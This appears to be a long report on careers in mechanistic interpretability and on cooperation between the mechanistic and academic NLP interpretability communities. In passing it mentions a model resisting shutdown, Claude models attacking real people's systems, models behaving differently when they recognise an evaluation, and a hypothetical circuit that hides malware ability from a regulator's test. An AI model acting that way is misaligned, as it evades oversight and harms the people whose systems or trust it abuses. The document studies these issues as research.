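Nanda stayed in interpretability even though he had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering models in time. He told Wiblin in July 2025 that he would be much less effective in another field. He likes quick feedback from experiments, finds the problems beautiful, and thinks that people who worry about neglected subjects often forget how much such preferences matter. He also didn't think a career in interpretability had become much less valuable, because he had become more hopeful about the field's more modest projects.

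He advises newcomers to consider interpretability if they are especially excited by it, but says those who are indifferent should probably choose an area with fewer people. If widely followed, this advice would reduce the number of people entering the field without affecting anyone who already works in it.

Others did leave the field. One researcher, who moved from mechanistic interpretability to other research on language models at the end of 2024, described the field as a bubble whose members drift towards ever more esoteric questions that make sense only to one another. He thought that work on sparse autoencoders outside a large company probably interested nobody beyond the field, though it could still be valuable. He left because he had come to doubt the work, much as Saphra and Wiegreffe feared many researchers would, and money had little to do with his decision.

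Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Lee Sharkey wrote a paper, listed by the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, on splitting a network's parameters into simple mechanisms. They later took different paths. Braun, Bushnaq and Sharkey carried on with reverse-engineering and published an improved version of the method. Heimersheim co-wrote the workshop poster on deception probes. Mendel stopped doing research and became a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, which gave him more influence over the field.

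Governments have also hired interpretability researchers. MATS features Joseph Bloom, who built open-source tools for studying sparse autoencoders and now leads model transparency work at the UK AI Security Institute. Sparse autoencoders have since disappointed many people, but his experience with them evidently didn't stop him from getting a senior post.

These are all people whose careers went well enough for others to notice. Someone who failed to get a second grant and took an ordinary software job is much less likely to write about it. MATS reports that 80 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, but that figure covers every subject. MATS also surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses. It warns that successful people were more likely to reply, and the results don't separate interpretability from other research. Neither source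 would show whether interpretability alumni had done noticeably worse than the rest.

### Which skills transfer?

The most transferable skill is running controlled experiments on a language model. An interpretability researcher learns to change one thing, hold everything else constant and see whether the output changes. She can change the model's activations or the wording of a prompt. The Google DeepMind team changed the prompt when it studied why a model resisted shutdown. Evaluating models and testing safeguards require the same skill, as well as the ability to spot convincing results that have a mundane explanation.

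Skills with probes and steering vectors transfer nearly as well because researchers can use these tools to monitor models and to test whether a model behaves differently when it recognises an evaluation. Improving a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction score and reverse-engineering tiny networks that perform a single algorithm are much more specialised skills. Nanda said in 2025 that work on such tiny networks had been popular three years earlier and was no longer very productive. A researcher who has done only this work may have excellent judgement but few results that another employer would recognise as relevant.

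The researcher who left in 2024 thought the field had taught him to be sceptical of his own findings and to get a first result quickly. But he didn't think it had taught him much about training, fine-tuning or evaluating language models, or about writing fast code for large experiments. He stressed that he was generalising from one case. Still, interpretability researchers can do a great deal with models that other people trained, so they could easily miss these skills, which AI companies value highly.

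Mathematics may matter more for getting a training place in interpretability than for doing the work. Of the five qualities that MATS scored in 2026, mathematical ability best predicted which applicants the interpretability streams ranked. It made almost no difference in the streams on dangerous capabilities. But Nanda told Wiblin that, with a few exceptions, he had only used linear algebra and the basics of probability, information theory and multidimensional optimisation. His stream is not in the MATS data, and other mentors may want people for more theoretical projects.

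### Other pressures on the same careers

Most people who fail to enter interpretability would probably have failed to enter another area of AI safety too. In the summer of 2026, none of MATS's interpretability streams ranked 563 of their 604 applicants. If those streams had ranked applicants at the same rate as the control streams, they would have ranked about 57 people instead of 41. Even if scepticism explained that whole difference, it would account for only about 16 of the 563 unranked applicants.

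Luck also plays a large part in who gets a training place. MATS (2026) analysed several cohorts and concluded that information from applications explains at most about 25 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows, so a rejected applicant might have done as well as many of those who got in. Applicants' chances also depend heavily on which project they choose. At SPAR, the most popular project in the autumn of 2025 attracted 249 applications and the least popular only five.

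People who miss out on one of the most sought-after places can still have a career in the field. Nanda's MATS stream begins with a paid trial for about 32 people, and about eight stay for the main research phase. According to *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, five people from the summer 2025 cohort who left after the trial found other mentors in the programme, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their trial projects into papers.

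Competition continues after training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications from research teams at 466 institutions for the first round of its Alignment Project, and funded 60. A postdoctoral researcher who was turned down could easily blame scepticism about interpretability, but at least 12 out of every 13 applications, across all subjects, were unsuccessful.

Automation could change how many junior researchers a team needs. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People had already defined these faults and could measure them, and a good proxy task has the same properties. The move towards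 pragmatic interpretability, which made the field's work easier to justify to funders, may therefore also have made it easier to automate.

Nanda had already noticed a milder effect in 2025. His latest MATS fellows were notably more productive than earlier groups, and he guessed that language models had sped them up. He thought the models helped beginners more than experts because they are good at explaining things. He also expected them to help interpretability more than frontier model development, since interpretability experiments tend to use short new programs and relatively little computing power. In the short run this helps newcomers, who can produce a respectable paper sooner. But it helps their competitors just as much, and a supervisor with good AI agents may eventually prefer using the agents to taking on another trainee. Interpreting results still takes judgement, which is harder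 to automate and which junior researchers have had less time to develop.

Senior staff at AI companies faced a different pressure from 8 October 2026, when Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice is about whom people work for and applies equally to someone who builds evaluations, so a researcher could follow it and still believe that interpretability is the most important work.

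Many safety researchers at AI companies would find it hard to leave and stay in the field. The 2025 headcount put 40 safety researchers at Anthropic and 17 at the two university interpretability groups it listed, led by Bau and Max Tegmark. Half of the Anthropic researchers would outnumber both groups combined. Many of those who left would have to compete for grants with people whom companies had not hired, and the former company researchers would have stronger publication records. A call for senior people to leave could therefore hurt junior researchers elsewhere, at least until funders created new posts.

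### Who is most exposed?

The researcher with most to lose from the scepticism has probably just finished a fellowship, has no permanent post, and has published only on a method that funders no longer favour. MATS offers extensions of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts it accepted about 80 per cent of the fellows who applied for one. After that she needs a job or a grant, and so many people compete for both that a funder could end her career in interpretability by slightly preferring someone else's proposal, even if it hasn't turned against the field.

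People who have not yet entered the field have less to lose, because they have not spent years on one technique and can apply to interpretability and control streams in the same round. A doctoral student whose university guarantees her funding also has some protection, because she can change her topic with her adviser's help. A postdoctoral researcher on a two-year grant has much less time to recover from a bad choice of method.

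Company employees are more likely to have to switch research problems than to lose their salaries, but junior staff have less say in the switch than people like Nanda, who helped design it. Employees who know how to train and evaluate models can move to another team more easily than those who have only studied circuits. Staff at a start-up such as Goodfire depend more on customers and investors than on the alignment community's opinion.

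Researchers committed to reverse-engineering whole networks are vulnerable at every career stage, but senior ones can usually find other work and may be able to keep some time for the old programme. Junior researchers have to persuade a mentor, then a funder or hiring manager, that their results will be useful within a few years. They could do this by building probes, and many would be wise to, but that would leave fewer people working on reverse-engineering whole networks.

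## Do the communities share enough goals to cooperate?

Researchers who want to keep reverse-engineering neural networks after their alignment grants end will need new colleagues and new reasons for the work. Academics in natural language processing (NLP) could supply both, since they were studying the internals of language models before the word "mechanistic" became fashionable. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe warned that the field might lose its alignment funding and argued that the two interpretability communities had too much in common to stay apart. Yet from 2021 until about 2023, the communities worked on the same kind of model but paid little attention to each other.

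### How two communities came to study the same models

Some of the academic tradition's ideas come from word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words. In 2013 researchers popularised a way of making these vectors where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen". Steering vectors are partly based on this work.

From about 2016, NLP researchers also trained probes to read grammar from a network's activations, looked for neurons that tracked sentiment or syntax, and studied which words a model attended to. Critics soon found faults with all these methods. Word vectors turned out to depend heavily on how common a word was, and in 2019 researchers argued about whether attention patterns explained a model's decisions. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the mechanistic community has since repeated the same debates, for example over whether correlation is enough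 or researchers must show causation.

Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in a part of machine learning where few people followed computational linguistics research. Saphra analysed the papers at a leading machine learning conference in 2020 and found that more than three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the computational linguistics conferences. In vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, and several studies had cast doubt on them. The new term therefore helped readers distinguish Olah's work on circuits from saliency maps.

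The name "mechanistic interpretability" became less informative in 2021, when Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, because NLP researchers had only occasionally borrowed saliency methods and were already relating models' behaviour to particular layers and components. Some of the group's work was still original. Earlier studies had mostly described attention heads one at a time, but the work on induction heads explained how two heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that it excited their own NLP community.

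The two groups also published in different places. Mechanistic researchers posted on forums and in chat groups that most NLP researchers didn't read, and many academics didn't know that a second community was growing there. The mechanistic researchers may have taken the academics' silence for a lack of interest. A few members of the alignment community argued against publishing because they feared that the findings would help people build more dangerous AI. Academics could hardly follow that advice, since universities hire and promote people largely for what they publish.

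### Who deserves the credit?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers began publishing at academic conferences in 2023, and NLP researchers complained on social media that the work presented old ideas as new. Jacob Andreas wrote that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, welcomed one paper as important but said it ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines.

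Dan Hendrycks co-wrote that paper, which was about reading and controlling models through their internal representations. He later recommended this approach as the alternative to mechanistic interpretability, so a funder who followed his advice would still face the dispute over credit.

Activation patching, the method behind the experiment with Babe Ruth and Michael Jordan, caused similar confusion. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda attributed the method to a paper published that year, but two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. The guide also classed activation patching as mechanistic and the paper as not mechanistic, even though the paper used the method to edit facts in a model. By then, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, people were using "mechanistic" to describe a culture more than a technique. Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct". Mechanistic researchers have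 since adopted some forms of saliency too, which removes the contrast that gave the field its name.

Missing citations affect academics' careers. Newcomers also lose time when they overlook older papers, which record mistakes as well as methods. NLP researchers learned that a badly designed probe could seem to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network. Such a probe has probably learned the task instead of reading the answer from the model. Years later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov and colleagues, described a related problem, in which sparse autoencoders scored well with the wrong features. Its title echoes that of a well-known 2018 paper on saliency maps.

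*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the other side's reply that detailed mechanistic explanations offered deeper insight into models' behaviour than the older methods did. This is a fair defence of the work on induction heads, but it doesn't excuse leaving out precedents. A better excuse is that many beginners had never come across the earlier papers, because popular tutorials began their reading lists on language models in 2021 or 2022.

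People outside NLP have the same grievance. One online commenter asked why mechanistic researchers mostly ignore work on inferring causes from data and on explainable AI, an older field that tries to justify a system's decisions to the people it affects. The commenter found it suspicious that a name meant to distance Olah's work from flawed methods now covered methods with the same flaws. The commenter also thought the disappointment with sparse autoencoders was predictable, and that the community should have been asking why it took so long to notice.

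Barez and colleagues partly answered such critics in a survey in November 2026. They trace the field's ideas to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work on how networks spread a concept over many units, and sparse autoencoders to research on sparse coding from the 1990s. They treat much of this older work as part of the field's own history. But surveys are meant to cover the literature. It is harder to tell whether researchers have become more careful about crediting earlier work in ordinary papers, and nobody seems to have measured it.

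### Why academics took the name

Despite these complaints, many NLP researchers began to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this mainly to incentives. The newer community had energy and money, and academics could show they were taking part in its conversation by using its term. Student societies at some elite universities discussed mechanistic interpretability over free pizza. Sasha Rush, then a professor at Cornell Tech, noticed that incoming doctoral students were most excited about it, so a professor who avoided the term might have lost students to one who used it.

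*Unboxing the Black Box*, however, reports that academia has not broadly adopted the term. Both accounts could be true, since a professor may use the term in a grant application or a talk to new students while most of her colleagues never use it. By 2026 Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, thought that scattered communities had increasingly converged under the name.

Their own definition depends on methods instead of social circles. Research counts as mechanistic if it examines a model's internal parts and intervenes on them to establish causes. A linguist who alters a network's representation of grammar and observes how its sentences change would qualify, even if she has never visited an alignment forum. Training a probe would not be enough unless she also tested whether changing the direction it found changes the model's behaviour. This definition is a better basis for cooperation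 than the cultural one because anyone can meet it.

### What does each group want?

People study model internals mainly to understand networks as scientists, to build better tools, or to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Many want all three but would rank them differently. Saphra and Wiegreffe list curiosity, social responsibility and the wish to improve their tools as motives that both communities share. They don't list catastrophic risk, though social responsibility could include reducing it.

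The differences show up when people choose projects. The ratings below are rough judgements of how much each project would contribute:

| Project | Science | Better tools | Lower catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model represents statements as true or false | High | High | High |
| Explaining how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects | High | Low | Low |
| Recovering new strategies from a network that plays chess or Go | High | Medium | Low |
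| Finding out why a company's model attacked a real computer system | Medium | High | High |

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers have already cooperated on studying how models represent truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's internal belief. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested the probes and found that they often relied on features that accompanied truth in the training examples but not in other texts. They also objected that information stored in a system isn't a belief unless the system uses it to guide its behaviour.

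Partly in response, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built new sets of true and false statements to test whether probes would work beyond their training examples. When they changed the model's activations along the direction their probe had identified, the model treated false statements as true and true ones as false, which was evidence that it used the information represented along that direction. Levinstein and Herrmann later proposed four conditions for calling a representation a belief, and suggested that a representation can meet them to varying degrees.

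Each group has its own reason to care about the result. A philosopher wants to know whether a language model has anything like beliefs, an engineer wants to catch false answers before customers see them, and an alignment researcher wants to notice when a model says something that it represents as false. They can all use the same datasets and intervention without accepting one another's reasons for doing the work.

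The communities would value research on grammar differently. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys" even though "cabinet" is closer. Suppose a researcher found the components that keep track of the plural subject, and showed by intervening on them that the model follows the structure of the sentence instead of its word order. A linguist could learn something about how much grammar a system can acquire from text alone. An engineer would gain little, because models already choose the right verb form, and an alignment donor would have no reason to think the finding made the world safer.

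Such a study might still help safety researchers indirectly. Linguists know a lot about what a correct account of grammatical agreement should look like, so grammar is a good test of interpretability tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a 2024 paper in which Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts compared causal interpretability methods on linguistic tasks. A tool that fails to find something as familiar as a plural is unlikely to find a hidden goal. But an alignment donor who funds grammar research for this reason mainly wants to test the tool, and will probably lose interest once it passes.

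The chess project divides people in much the same way. A network that plays chess or Go may find solutions its developers never anticipated, and Barez and colleagues think researchers could recover this knowledge by studying the network's internals. That may appeal to both scientists and investors, but it has little to do with whether AI systems will deceive anyone.

Investigations of incidents create the opposite problem, because academics may share a company's goal completely and still have no way to take part. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has put a lot of effort into explaining why Claude models attacked real people's systems, and an academic might find these cases as fascinating as anything in her own field. But she can't access the model's internals to repeat the analysis, and she could hardly base a student's thesis on an incident that only the company can study.

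### Is shared curiosity enough?

Saphra and Wiegreffe base their case on curiosity and on the belief that people should understand the tools they use. These motives don't depend on what the alignment community thinks. This is a good reason to expect that some people would continue doing interpretability research even if everyone in that community decided it can't prevent a catastrophe.

Shared curiosity about neural networks is a fairly weak reason to expect the two communities to keep cooperating. Both were already curious between 2021 and 2023, yet they ignored each other for most of that time. Saphra and Wiegreffe say academics took up the "mechanistic" label largely because of the newer community's energy and resources. If money brought the communities together, they could separate again without it, even if their members stayed curious.

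The most prominent mechanistic teams have also moved away from choosing work out of curiosity. In 2025 Williams and colleagues still wrote that the field mainly sought scientific understanding, although safety concerns motivated it. That December Nanda, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind warned that "being intellectually satisfying isn't the same as being important". They accept projects that begin in curiosity, within limits, but advise researchers to start in a setting that is robustly useful to study. The grammar project would probably fail this test, since it is hard to see which problem on the way to safe AI it would help solve.

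Some members of the alignment community distrust curiosity as a motive for research. When Richard Ngo defended open-ended science in the comments on DeepMind's announcement, another commenter asked whether curiosity had got humanity into its present trouble, since it had driven most AI progress until recently. This commenter hesitated to encourage even safety researchers to follow their interests. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that the field put this aim on hold when it turned to scaling up deep learning and pursuing scores that were easy to measure. He admitted that his explanation was easy to construct in hindsight. Saphra and Wiegreffe hoped that curiosity would unite people, but it worries some of the people they want to unite.

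Even researchers who agree to pursue understanding may need different kinds of explanation. Williams and colleagues point out that a biologist can study an ecosystem, an animal, a cell or a molecule, and that none of these is the only correct level of explanation. They expect the same of neural networks, where the best way to divide a model into parts will depend on whether someone wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. They are defending mechanistic interpretability against Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott's charge of reductionism, but their argument also implies that a linguist and a safety team could each produce a correct account of the same model and have little use for the other's.

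The two communities would still have a use for each other's methods, since both need software for changing activations, datasets with known answers and controls that show when a probe is misleading. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often judge an explanation by whether it seems plausible, and they count better evaluation among the field's most pressing problems. Researchers who care only about grammar can be misled by a bad explanation, as can those who care only about catastrophe, so both groups would benefit from better tests. Cooperation on tests seems more likely to last than cooperation based on a shared sense of wonder, because both sides need the tests.

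No one yet knows how well the communities would cooperate if funding fell. The largest alignment-motivated funder more than tripled its technical safety grants in 2025, so the cooperation of the past few years took place while budgets were growing. If budgets shrink, academics and former alignment grantees may compete for the same university posts and government grants.

### Where they have worked together

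In December 2023, the organisers of BlackboxNLP tried to bring the communities together by inviting mechanistic researchers to join a panel at their workshop. Belinkov had already urged them to submit papers, arguing that shared conferences would help the community grow even if people disagreed about methods. Nanda conceded in the discussion that mechanistic researchers had begun to approach general machine learning conferences but not the specialised NLP ones, where people had similar goals. One obstacle was that the main computational linguistics association restricted posting papers online before review, though it has since lifted those restrictions.

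The invitation had limited success. In slides for a late 2024 talk on their paper, Saphra and Wiegreffe observed that members of the mechanistic community rarely attended NLP conferences or BlackboxNLP, despite the outreach. The speaker also planned to ask for a show of hands from people who identified with the NLP community, and then from those who identified with the mechanistic one, though by then many people presumably identified with both.

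Academics have more often gone to the newcomers' meetings. Experienced NLP researchers spoke at an invitation-only workshop at MIT in 2023 and at two workshop series that began in 2024. Nanda, Tegmark and Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University were among the organisers of one, a mechanistic interpretability workshop at a major machine learning conference. David Bau and Tegmark helped to set up the other, a New England workshop. These events brought the two communities together, but mechanistic researchers with their own workshops have less reason to attend BlackboxNLP, so part of the old division between venues remains.

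*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in January 2025, has co-authors from companies, non-profits and universities. Sharkey and colleagues included Stephen Casper, one of the field's sharper critics. Getting them to agree on a list of problems was an achievement. But they wrote it for Schmidt Sciences, so a donor supported this cooperation too.

Goodfire and Anthropic hosted a meeting in August 2025. In his paper for it, Potts asked for three things that he said would attract more of his colleagues to the field: deeper theory, careful studies of things people already care about, and more cases in which interpretability improves a model. An alignment researcher could support each of these more easily than his advice to diversify away from AI safety.

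Williams and colleagues proposed a more lasting partnership with philosophers. They answered the objection that interpretability researchers can do the philosophy themselves by saying that some do, but that they often borrow ideas without knowing the debates around them and risk repeating work philosophers have already done. NLP researchers had made the same complaint about probing, but without offering to help.

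Their best example concerns three imaginary circuits that all withhold information. One hides a model's ability to write malware when it detects a regulator's test. Another suppresses the home addresses of public figures. The third makes the model refer a user with chest pain and difficulty breathing to emergency care instead of offering a diagnosis. A detector that looks only for concealed information might flag all three, but a developer should remove only the first. Circuit analysis cannot settle that choice, which depends on who has a right to the information and what will happen to the user. Safety teams therefore have a practical reason to consult philosophers, whether or not they share the philosophers' interest in the nature of lying.

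People who study the mathematics of how networks learn have also offered to cooperate. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes "a unique opportunity for cooperation" with mechanistic interpretability, which it calls still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. Interpretability researchers would supply observations to explain, such as a circuit that appears suddenly during training. Theorists would try to state the field's assumptions precisely and explain how mechanisms develop. Both interpretability communities already study training, so this could give committed reverse-engineers a reason to continue that is unrelated to catastrophe. It would provide few jobs, though, because theorists can't pay many salaries.

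The survey by Barez and colleagues comes closest so far to the connection that Saphra and Wiegreffe asked for. Its contributors include Saphra, Yoshua Bengio and Hassan Sajjad, who was probing translation systems with Belinkov by 2017. The survey also handles the old dispute about venues sensibly, citing forum posts and company reports alongside conference papers and using colour in its overview of the field to distinguish formally published work from the rest.

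Only one of its contributors listed an Anthropic affiliation, alongside MIT, and none listed Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Almost two years earlier, Anthropic and DeepMind each had several people on the *Open Problems* paper. Company researchers may have been busy, and many still publish with academics elsewhere. But they have the closest access to the most capable models. Without them, a partnership of linguists, philosophers and safety-minded professors would have to work mostly on models that anyone can download.
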